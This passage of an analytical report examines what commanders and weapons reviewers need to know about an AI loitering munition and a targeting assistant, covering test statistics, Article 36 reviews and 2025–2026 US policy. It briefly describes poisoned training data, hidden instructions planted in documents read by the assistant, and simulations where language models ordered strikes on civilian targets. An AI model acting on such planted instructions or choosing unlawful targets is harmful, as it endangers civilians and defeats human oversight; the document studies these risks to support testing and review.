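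Testers of a learned system have no such physics to rely on. The model in case A might do well in desert and forest but fail in a snow-covered town, and tighter limits on its use help only if someone thought to list the condition that makes it fail.

Updates are a further difficulty. Engineers who change one function of a missile's software can often say which other functions the change will affect. But retraining a neural network may alter nearly every weight, and a version with a better average score can fail on images that the previous version handled correctly. Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. However, some of its more specific provisions suit hand-written software better, because they call for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state", and possibly of the whole system if the table of transitions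 between states changes. Retraining the munition's model could change what the munition attacks without changing its states, such as searching, tracking and attacking. The senior officials would have to review the weapon again only if its algorithms or intended uses differed substantially from what they had approved.

The assistant in case B is harder to fit into this arrangement. The American principle on reliability calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A staff officer can type almost anything into a language model, so a concept-of-use document would have to define the permitted tasks narrowly, such as summarising reports of a certain type in certain languages. Otherwise the tests may have little in common with daily use.

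It is therefore reasonable to rely on others for the case A munition over open desert by day, provided that the installed model is the tested version. It is not reasonable over the snow-covered town unless somebody has checked. The directive makes the services and the testing officials responsible for noticing when a changed environment calls for new tests. It gives the commander no explicit part in this, although the commander will often be the first to see the snow. A commander who sees it should assume that the certificate doesn't cover those conditions and ask whether the munition has been tested in them, as the duty to take feasible precautions would also suggest.

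### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The United States has not changed its rule on what commanders must understand, but it has moved to reduce the staff overseeing the testing that informs them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to oversee standards for realistic testing and to judge whether the weapons under its oversight have met them.

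On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is not a statute, so on this wording the board could waive the directive's testing rules. Federal law also requires operational testing of major programmes, but a cheap munition may not count as one.

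The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. This matters mainly for case B, where testers would have at most a month to find out how a new model's mistakes differ from the old one's, and instructors would have to teach the difference in the same month. One of the strategy's projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department intends to replace this kind of software faster than any other, although Directive 3000.09 covers it least.

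The strategy requires new contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive measures against the company. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model, but it also affects what users know. A developer may restrict a use because it doubts that its product is suitable for it. If the contract removes the restriction, the department needs the evidence behind that doubt, but the strategy does not require suppliers to provide it. The documentation it does require is the kind that lets other companies connect their software.

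President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) points partly the other way. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders standardised test methods. It also orders a curriculum, due within 120 days, to keep relevant personnel informed about the capabilities and limitations of current AI. It bars companies from materially modifying a system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule helps commanders rely on test results, because it should stop a supplier from silently replacing the tested model.

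The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews after that. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of a rapid update and asked what safeguards the department had in case the revision compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require reports to Congress on incidents, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

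Analysts disagree about how far the update should go. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a limited revision. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs other weapons. It would include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might cover case B. But the proposed definition still requires that the system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude an assistant that only makes proposals, however readily its users accept them.

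More recently, the Pentagon has said it wants an Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, and a memo of 30 November set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Robotics specialists could eventually give commanders someone nearby to ask, but the reported milestones include no standard for what commanders should know.

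On balance, the American changes have left the formal expectation unchanged, or raised it slightly through the new curriculum. They have also made it harder to meet, because commanders can learn a system's limitations only after someone has found them, and there are now fewer testers, who have less time to look.

### The documents against the four properties

These documents treat reliability more consistently than any other property. None of them names predictability as a principle, and they mostly discuss explainability in terms of what people should understand.

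| Document | Predictability | Reliability | Traceability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Weapon must function "as anticipated" | Testing must assess it | Auditable technologies and data sources | "Explainable by" relevant personnel |
| Department of Defense, AI ethical principles | Not named | Named; testing within defined uses | Named; auditable methods plus understanding | Not named; partly covered by "traceable" |
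| Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 and the 2022 principles | Not named | Named | Audit of systems or outputs | Covered by "understanding" |
| NATO principles | Not named | Named; testing and certification | Named | Named |
| Political Declaration | Not named | Testing of safety and effectiveness | Auditable methods and documentation | Not named; users must sufficiently understand |
| White House, NSPM-11 | Not named | Named and defined | Not named | Not named |

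## Turning the requirement into questions for a weapons review

Before a commander receives a page of limits on a weapon's use, somebody should have checked whether armed forces can use the weapon lawfully within those limits. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer needs a fairly definite idea of what the weapon will do, so a general demand for understanding has to become a list of answerable questions.

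### How an Article 36 review works

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but few appear to carry out the reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article that put the number known to do so at fewer than 20. SIPRI has compiled descriptions of the procedure in nine countries, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review new weapons anyway, the United States expressly as a matter of policy. Buchan argues that the Geneva Conventions oblige them to, because every state must respect and ensure respect for IHL. He considers this duty narrower than Article 36, which starts earlier and also covers human rights law, environmental law and any other rules that bind the state.

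Article 36 does not say who must do the review. The ICRC (2016) holds that each party needs at least a formal procedure, ready for use whenever there is a new weapon to review, and that other parties may ask about it. Buchan reads the article more loosely and would accept an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, provided they have the expertise. He doubts that commanders in the field would have that expertise for complex AI.

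Reviewers depend on engineers and testers for specifications, computer models, trial results and records of how the developers trained the system. Private companies hold much of this evidence. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) point out that trade secrets, classification and worries about liability can keep it from the state, which still has to do the review. A ministry should therefore secure access in the purchase contract, while it still has bargaining power.

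The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts to study it, and reviewers examine it more closely as the project moves into development. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review rather than simply adopt the view of the manufacturer or another government. Reviewers check the weapon again before it enters service, though more briefly if they have already approved it.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and can reject it, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can turn that result into a checklist for commanders. Goussac and Liivoja think reviews of military AI should generally identify such conditions instead of giving a single verdict, since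 the lawfulness of many systems depends less on their design than on where and how people use them. Reviews are often secret, so the conditions may be the only part a commander sees.

Case B less clearly needs a review, because the assistant is not a weapon. Buchan would include it as a "means of warfare", which covers equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. He applies this test to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly propose people and buildings as targets, and finds that both qualify even though humans make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain would not qualify. But the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American version of the assistant might never be reviewed.

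### Eight questions with checkable answers

According to the ICRC's position paper, users of an autonomous weapon must understand what its sensors are and how they work, its target profile, and its potential effects in the circumstances of use, including the effects of error, malfunction, tampering and enemy deception.

A question is usable in a weapons review if the reviewer can say beforehand which answer would count against the weapon. For example, a tester can check the distance at which a camera loses sight of an antenna in haze, but not whether a commander "understands the sensors". The table below turns the ICRC's list into six usable questions and adds one about warnings, from William Boothby's essay for the Lieber Institute, and one about updates. The last column contains invented entries for case A, short enough for a commander to use.

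| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who must hold the full answer | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the sensors measure? | Specifications; trials at different ranges and in different light and weather | Developer and testers | "Camera only. Not in haze or after dusk." |
| What triggers the target profile? | Records of the training images; trials with altered scenes; interpretability work | Developer and reviewer | "May strike lorries with cranes. Does not check for people nearby." |
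| How often does it err in the circumstances of use? | Trials that match the place and season, with separate rates for each kind of object | Testers and reviewer | "Expect 5 false matches per 1,000 lorries." |
| How does it malfunction? | Trials with deliberate faults; failure records | Engineers and maintenance crews | "If the link fails, it flies on for 10 minutes, then dives into the ground." |
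| Could someone have tampered with it? | Records of who handled the data and weights; security tests | Developer and security staff | "Installed version matches the approved one." |
| How does it react to deception? | Trials against a team that plays the enemy | Testers and intelligence staff | "Inflatable decoys fool it. Two seen in this sector." |
| Does it signal its own failure? | Counts of faults that produced no warning | Testers and operators | "No warning if the lens is dirty." |
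| What does an update change? | Old and new versions in the same trials | Developer, testers and reviewer | "New limit: do not use over snow." |

The sensor question is the easiest for case A. The ICRC compares it with knowing whether a guided bomb follows GPS signals or a laser. Aircrew who know that smoke can block the laser can judge when to leave a laser-guided bomb behind, even if they know nothing about its electronics.

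Nobody can read the target profile out of the network's weights, so the useful answer is a list of what sets the munition off, especially the wrong things, and what the profile leaves out. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) notes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system might reliably hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of the civilians around them. The munition in case A would also ignore civilians, because its score measures only how much an object resembles a radar vehicle. A commander who has read only about its accuracy might assume that it will not attack when bystanders are present.

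Ordinary trials cannot settle the question about tampering. Goussac and Liivoja warn that a model trained on a manipulated dataset may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal. If an enemy had added doctored images that taught the model to ignore any vehicle with a certain painted mark, trials would not expose the flaw unless the mark appeared in them. The reviewer therefore also needs to know where the images came from and who could have changed them.

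Tests of how the system handles deception should cover false targets as well as hidden ones. If an enemy disguises a radar, the attacker wastes a munition, but if the enemy alters the appearance of a school bus, to use Buchan's example, the change can make the system misidentify the bus as a military transport.

Boothby wants testers to find out whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. The munition can easily report a dead camera, but reporting that it has mistaken a crane for an antenna is much harder, because any sign of uncertainty would have to come from the network that made the mistake. Boothby also says that testers must list every factor that can cause poor performance and test for all of them, but no tester can be sure that such a list is complete for a learned system. A reviewer could ask for a list that can be added to, and for the name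 of the person who adds to it and informs the units that already have the weapon.

Answers are of little use if they stay with the developer, or if nobody looks for them. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, recall that an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war that began in 2003. One main cause was that its developers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them either.

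In case B, the reports that reach the assistant take the place of the sensors, and the reviewer should ask which languages, formats and sources it handles badly. The closest equivalent to a target profile is whatever in those reports leads it to propose a target, together with the staff's written instructions. Testers can measure its errors by running it on old cases that analysts have already worked through and counting omitted reports, merged identities and claims that no source supports. A typical malfunction would be to ignore the end of a very long file. An enemy could deceive the assistant with planted reports or with hidden instructions in a document. Warnings are a particular weakness, because a language model's guesses may read as fluently as its factual statements.

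The intelligence staff must know many of these answers themselves, because they choose the reports and write the instructions. The commander may need only two rules. The staff must check every named person against the original reports, and nobody may treat a summary that mentions no civilians as evidence that there are none.

### Whether an opaque system is unpredictable

A reviewer might have good answers to all eight questions and still be unable to explain the network's scores. Buchan thinks that a weapon with an excellent record but no sound technical explanation for that record may comply with the law by "more luck than judgement". The ICRC demands that weapons be understandable, predictable and explainable to reviewers as well as users.

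An opaque system can still be predictable, however. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, compares opaque AI to a combat dog. A good handler can't look into the dog's mind but can usually predict what it will do, probably better than an animal psychologist who knows more about what drives dogs in general. A network with frozen weights is in one respect more regular than a dog, because it normally gives the same image the same score every time. If the scenes in the trials are typical of those the munition will meet, its error rate in the trials is a good guide to its error rate in use, whatever the network is doing inside.

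This stops being true when the mix of scenes changes. Suppose that the error rate of 0.5 per cent for lorries in case A is an average. The model mistakes 8 per cent of lorries with cranes for radar vehicles but only 0.2 per cent of the others, and 4 per cent of the lorries in the trials had cranes:

0.04 × 8% + 0.96 × 0.2% ≈ 0.5%

Near a construction depot, half of the lorries might have cranes:

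0.50 × 8% + 0.50 × 0.2% = 4.1%

Among 60 lorries, that means about 2.5 false matches instead of 0.3, almost as many as the 2.7 radar vehicles the munition would correctly find there. The network is unchanged and no more opaque than before, but its opacity is harmful when nobody knows that cranes affect the false-match rate. If the testers had reported the two rates separately, a planner could have seen the danger in an aerial photograph of the depot.

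The comparison with dogs is also limited because a handler may work with one animal for years, while a loitering munition that finds a target flies only once. Its operator can get to know it only through simulators and other launches, and an update can make that experience outdated.

Boothby asks whether good test results are enough if the system may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences. If every radar in the case A trials stood on prepared earth, and no other object did, a model that had learned to recognise the earth would score the same as one that had learned to recognise the antenna. More trials of the same kind would not reveal which one the model had learned. The scores are evidence only about places where radars and prepared earth go together, and the enemy can park its radars elsewhere. The reviewer should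 not accept the scores on their own for those other places.

Testers can sometimes discover that a munition selects targets for the wrong reason without examining the network's internals. They can put a radar on tarmac and a lorry on prepared earth, and see which one the munition selects. But they will only do this if they already suspect that the munition is responding to the earth. Interpretability methods might reveal a reason that nobody had suspected. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, described an early version of this hope, in which explanations provided during simulated tests would show operators which cues a weapon prioritised.

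### How deep the understanding must go

Wood concludes that explainability is mainly useful to people who design and troubleshoot AI systems. When a weapon flies unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation, and an explanation prepared before launch would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light the weapon might meet. He also fears that explanations could make armed forces complacent, leading them to put poorly trained people in charge because they believe anyone can follow the reasons on a screen.

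Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, is far more worried about doing without explanations. He argues in *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that commanders who cannot see how a system weighed civilian harm against military advantage may lose control of the proportionality assessment, possibly without knowing it. They also cannot properly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to propose it.

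Specifying what the system does resolves much of this disagreement. In case A, the commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage before launch, using error rates and knowledge of the area, and the munition does none of this weighing. Sullivan's objection is much stronger against an assistant in case B that ranks targets by value or calls the expected harm acceptable, because it would be making a judgment that the law assigns to a person. An explanation of the ranking would help, but it would be safer for the reviewer to forbid that use and require the assistant to cite the reports behind each proposal.

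Opacity can also come from deliberate concealment or users' lack of technical knowledge, which Sullivan separates from the deeper mismatch between how neural networks and people process information. Contracts, security clearances and training can reduce the first two. If a supplier calls the model a black box, the reviewer should ask whether nobody understands how it works or the supplier is withholding information.

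Kwik and Van Engers offer the most practical way to divide the work between engineers and commanders. They conclude that AI with no interpretability at all is inconsistent with states' obligations. But they do not think it realistic for commanders to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake. Commanders need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation they face. Interpretability belongs mainly in development, when engineers can still correct the faults they find and tell users about the weaknesses that remain.

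The ICRC's list is compatible with this. In one sentence, the ICRC does ask for an understanding of how the sensors and algorithms process what they measure, but it connects this to whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures could affect performance. Someone who knows how those conditions affect performance has most of the understanding the rule is meant to secure.

Functional understanding should therefore be enough for approval if it includes good reason to believe that the test results apply to the intended circumstances. That reason can come from mechanistic understanding, very varied trials, or conditions of use so narrow that little can differ from the trials. If the reviewer has none of these, even excellent test results are not enough. This standard is somewhat more permissive than that of Kwik and Van Engers, whose conclusion also rests on the duty to find and correct the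 causes of violations after an attack.

The strength of the grounds should depend on what is at stake. Boothby suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different applications of AI. He thinks a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten on a scale from zero to ten, and most uses of force a high or very high score. National policy would set the thresholds, testers would measure each system, and reviewers would decide whether it passed. Reviewers would not have to invent a standard for each weapon, and commanders would know that a standard existed.

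A single score would hide too much, though. Wood, drawing on research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, distinguishes trust that a system is capable and reliable from trust that it is sincere and ethical, and a high mark for one could conceal a low mark for the other. Boothby also wants to measure how opaque the system is, but a reviewer could not work out from that figure how many lorries the munition will hit.

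It would be better to attach thresholds to the separate questions in the table. For case A, a policy might allow one false match per 1,000 civilian vehicles near a town and ten per 1,000 in open desert, and set a separate minimum for resisting decoys. If the munition made five false matches per 1,000, it would meet the limit for the desert but not for the town. Requiring a ten on Boothby's scale, which means absolute confidence, would in practice ban learned systems, because no amount of testing can provide that confidence.

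### When an update requires a new review

Reviewers approve the version of a weapon they examined. According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects, including changes caused by machine learning if they affect how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. Buchan would require a new review only if the change is material. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel is not a material change, but enabling software that passively defended a state's own networks to pursue an enemy into the enemy's networks is. He rejects the idea, which he finds in Australian guidance and elsewhere, that AI weapons need review throughout their lives.

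Retraining the munition in case A is hard to classify under this test, because its engineers cannot tell from the new weights whether the change is material and have to test the weapon to find out. A sensible rule would be to repeat the trials after every retraining and return the weapon to the reviewers if any result crosses a limit set in the original approval. For example, if errors on lorries with cranes rose from 8 to 12 per cent and crossed that limit, the munition would go back even if its overall average had improved.

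A weapon may need another legal review even when its software stays the same. Boothby says that further legal advice is necessary if the intended circumstances or manner of use change, as they would if a force moved the munition from the desert to a snow-covered town. Buchan adds that a state must repeat the review when its own legal obligations change.

Any rule of this kind would be hard to apply to the assistant in case B, because its proposals could change if the supplier replaced the model, the staff rewrote their instructions or a new stream of reports came in. Goussac and Liivoja observe that suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service and modify it while it is in use, and they leave open when it becomes "new". They also note that the duty to ensure respect for IHL, unlike Article 36, also covers existing weapons and the period after fielding, which makes it a more natural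 basis for reviewing such systems. If updates arrive every month, lawyers cannot realistically repeat the whole review each time. They would have to approve a set of tests in advance and specify which results oblige the staff to stop using the assistant.

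## What testing can establish about behaviour

Several questions in a weapons review are about rates, such as how often the munition in case A mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle. Testers estimate these rates by showing the system many examples, counting the failures and working out which failure rates are compatible with that count. This method assumes that the trials are independent of one another and resemble the circumstances of use, but military trials often break both assumptions.

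### What a clean record supports

Suppose that each trial puts one civilian lorry in front of the munition's camera, and that a failure is a false match. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time:

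(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a munition completes 600 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is just under 0.5 per cent, so testers can claim a rate "below 0.5 per cent". To claim "below 0.1 per cent", they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Either claim can still be wrong. For example, a munition with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent would complete 600 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

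About 300 trials without a false match would support the limit suggested earlier for open desert, ten false matches per 1,000 vehicles. The limit of one per 1,000 near a town would take about 3,000 such trials, which would be difficult for test offices that are losing staff.

Failures quickly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure in 600 trials, the bound is about 0.8 per cent. With three, it is 1.3 per cent, although the observed rate is only 0.5 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems for a defined set of operating conditions, gives a formula for the margin of error around an observed rate. By this formula, testers need about 3,070 randomly chosen trials to estimate a rate of 0.5 per cent to within 0.25 percentage points.

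After a failure, developers will want to retrain the model and test it again. The earlier trials then no longer count towards the bound, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a developer trains ten versions that all have a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and tests each on its own 600 lorries, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will have a clean record. Seeing only that version's results would mislead a reviewer, who should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested.

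### Trials that resemble one another

In real trials, test cases usually come in batches. A test team might visit 20 sites and film 30 lorries at each. The lorries at one site share light, dust and background, and are probably of the same few makes. If the model handles the first 29 correctly, it will probably handle the thirtieth correctly too, so the thirtieth adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965. It depends on the number of trials in each group, m, and on the correlation within groups, ρ. The correlation is 0 if the result for one lorry gives no information about the others at its site, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2:

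design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8

effective number of trials = 600 / 6.8 ≈ 88

A clean record in 88 independent trials supports only "below 3.3 per cent", a bound nearly seven times as high as before.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective number of trials into the formula for the bound is only a heuristic, because the design effect approximates a variance. It recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate. With the same figures, that model gives a bound of about 1.7 per cent. If all the lorries at a site pass or fail together, there are effectively only 20 trials, and the bound is 14 per cent. The same 600 trials without a failure can therefore support an upper bound anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per cent, depending on how closely results within a site are linked.

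Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it has no failures to compare. They have to borrow a value from earlier versions or similar systems, and measured values differ widely. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between closely related questions for the 12 best language models they tested. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a set of test questions about industrial maintenance, in groups of about 45 that share a rule. The correlation within groups is about 0.9, so the whole set provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions.

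Which correlation testers should use also depends on what they are estimating. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median but about 621 for the 95th percentile. In case A, testers need the correlation between false matches, which may differ from the correlation between the network's raw scores.

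*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) suggests treating the number of groups as the main measure of sample size, because the correlation is rarely known precisely. That seems the right default for a weapons review. A reviewer should ask how many sites the team visited before asking how many lorries it filmed. If the team films three lorries at each of 200 sites, and the correlation is still 0.2, the 600 trials are worth about 429 independent ones and the bound is 0.7 per cent. The extra travel costs money but makes the evidence much better.

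A different kind of correlation arises when a model has to pass several tests that tend to miss the same flaws. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how many tests a team needs when it is choosing from 1,000 flawed models and 10 good ones. Each test wrongly passes 30 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the good ones. For a 99 per cent chance that a model which passes every test is good, the team needs 8 tests if they are independent, 74 if their underlying scores have a correlation of 0.3, and 5,182 if the correlation is 0.5. The pool of models in this example is unusually bad, but the results are still a reason not to put much weight on a long list of desert trials that all test much the same thing.

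### What the rates mean over a target area

Suppose the munition in case A searches an area with 4 radar vehicles and 200 civilian lorries. An improved version of its model detects 95 per cent of radar vehicles and mistakes 0.5 per cent of lorries for radar vehicles. On average, it would correctly detect 3.8 radar vehicles and make 1 false match.

If dust and a low sun push the false-match rate to 5 per cent, there are 10 false matches instead of 1. If the munition meets the vehicles in random order and strikes the first match, the chance that it hits a lorry rises from about 18 per cent to about 71 per cent. The detection rate is still 95 per cent, so a report that gave only that figure would not show the change.

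With 600 clean trials in 20 groups, the upper bound is 3.3 per cent, so the test results are compatible with almost 7 false matches among the 200 lorries. A planner who has heard only "no failures in 600 trials" might reasonably expect none. The proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attack may be expected to cause, which sounds more like a best estimate than a worst case. The planner should have both the best estimate and the upper bound, because a best estimate based on so little evidence could easily be wrong.

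### Distribution shift

A distribution shift, such as the change from clear air to dust, can raise the false-match rate tenfold without any fault in the munition. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

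In the paper's second, less obvious example, developers train a system on many kinds of landscape but hold field trials only in temperate Europe, and they keep adjusting the system until it does well there. It may then do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. More testing in one place can therefore make a system less reliable elsewhere. The paper doesn't measure these risks, so its examples don't show how large the loss would be.

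Shift is easiest to handle when only the mix of familiar things changes. Testers can then re-weight their results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes doing this by giving each class of test case its expected share in use. A planner who knows the separate error rates for lorries with and without cranes can do this for a construction depot. But some of those rates may rest on very little evidence. If 4 per cent of the 600 lorries in the trials had cranes, there were only 24 of them. Even if the system made no errors in 24 independent trials, testers could conclude only that its error rate for lorries with cranes is below 12 per cent. This imprecision matters most near a depot where half the lorries have cranes.

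Re-weighting cannot account for conditions that appeared in none of the trials, and in war an enemy will look for such conditions. Once the enemy learns that a certain kind of netting or decoy fools the munition, it will use more of it, and a fixed set of trials cannot represent conditions that the enemy is deliberately changing.

Testers can at least estimate how much they have not yet seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt a 1953 method for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. If new species still appear often, many more probably remain to be found. Their version calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next trial will reveal a new type of failure. Testers can check the bound after every trial and stop when it is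 low enough. Such repeated checking would invalidate a bound calculated for a fixed number of trials, but the statistical guarantee for this one still holds.

The method was tried on records of AI agents writing software, whose failures had been sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10 per cent. A method like this could estimate how much is missing from the testers' list of causes of poor performance. However, it requires trials that are drawn at random from the conditions of use, or that differ from them in a known way, and nobody can draw such a sample before a war.

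### Detectors, conformal prediction and proofs

Developers have three further tools for limiting what a network does in conditions the trials may not have covered. All three can be useful, but they guarantee less than their names suggest.

A detector of unfamiliar input is meant to flag images unlike those used in training. One common design compares the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on the training images, and blocks the strike if the two differ too much. Developers can set the limit so that the detector blocks only, say, 5 per cent of familiar images, but they cannot guarantee that it will catch a given share of unfamiliar ones, because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar images.

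Testers can measure the detector's performance in one new condition at a time. In snow, it might block 8 of 10 false matches. It would probably also block many genuine radars, since they would be just as snowy, but for a weapon this kind of failure is often acceptable. The more serious weakness is that a dangerous image can look familiar. If the model relies on prepared earth to recognise a radar, a lorry parked on such ground may closely resemble the training images, and the detector would let the strike go ahead.

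Conformal prediction uses examples to set a threshold that is guaranteed to limit the error rate. Suppose the developer collects images of 199 civilian lorries not used in training and records the network's radar score for each. The developer then allows a strike only if a vehicle scores higher than all 199. If the next lorry comes from the same source, each of the 200 lorries is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent. This holds however good or bad the network is, and nobody needs to know how it works.

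In general, for n examples and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 199 examples and a rate of 0.5 per cent, k is 199, which corresponds to the highest score. More commonly, developers use the method to produce a list of possible labels, such as "radar vehicle or lorry", that includes the right one with a chosen probability.

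The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 199 lorries that the developer might have collected, but the developer has only one set, which may be unlucky. For a single set, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5 per cent, the same as the formula for clean trials gives for 199 trials. The guarantee also depends on the new lorry being interchangeable with the old ones, and distribution shift breaks this assumption. Some versions correct for a shift, but only if the developer knows or can estimate how the new conditions differ from the old. The method also does not ensure that the munition is useful, because a poor network could meet the guarantee by almost never scoring a real radar above the threshold.

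Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. Take a single unit of a network that calculates max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then:

lowest output: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

highest output: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

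No input in these ranges can push the output above 1.1, and nobody has to test any of them. The program passes the ranges from layer to layer until it reaches the final score. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary at each layer, so this quick method may fail to prove a true claim. Exact methods avoid the problem by treating each unit's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, but each additional unit can double the number of cases.

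Proofs are most useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved properties of experimental networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which had 300 units each and took inputs such as distance, angle and speed. An engineer can define "the other aircraft is far away" as a range of distances, but nobody can define "this is a civilian lorry" as a range of pixel values. For case A, an engineer could prove that the score for one photograph of a lorry stays below the threshold if no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent. That proof would not cover a lorry with a crane, because the crane would change some pixels by more than 1 per cent.

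The hand-written software around the network is better suited to proof. Engineers may be able to prove that the munition never starts an attack outside the commander's search area or after the time window closes, whatever score the network produces. The proof would assume that the munition knows its position, and an enemy could make that assumption false by jamming or faking satellite signals. Even so, proven limits on area and time would restrict the consequences of a false match without anyone having to understand the network, and reviewers should probably ask for such proofs more often.

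### Tests of language models on military decisions

To test the assistant in case B, somebody has to judge whether each proposed target was lawful and well supported. Case A requires little such judgement, because a vehicle either is a radar vehicle or isn't. Researchers have handled this difficulty in different ways, and none of the studies below tests exactly what the assistant does.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes simulations in which language models played out an air war. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions for each nation every turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models.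 Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent.

All three models sometimes chose a target that no reading of the rule of distinction allows. The average number of expected civilian deaths per strike on dual-use and civilian targets also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after one answer would have missed this rise.

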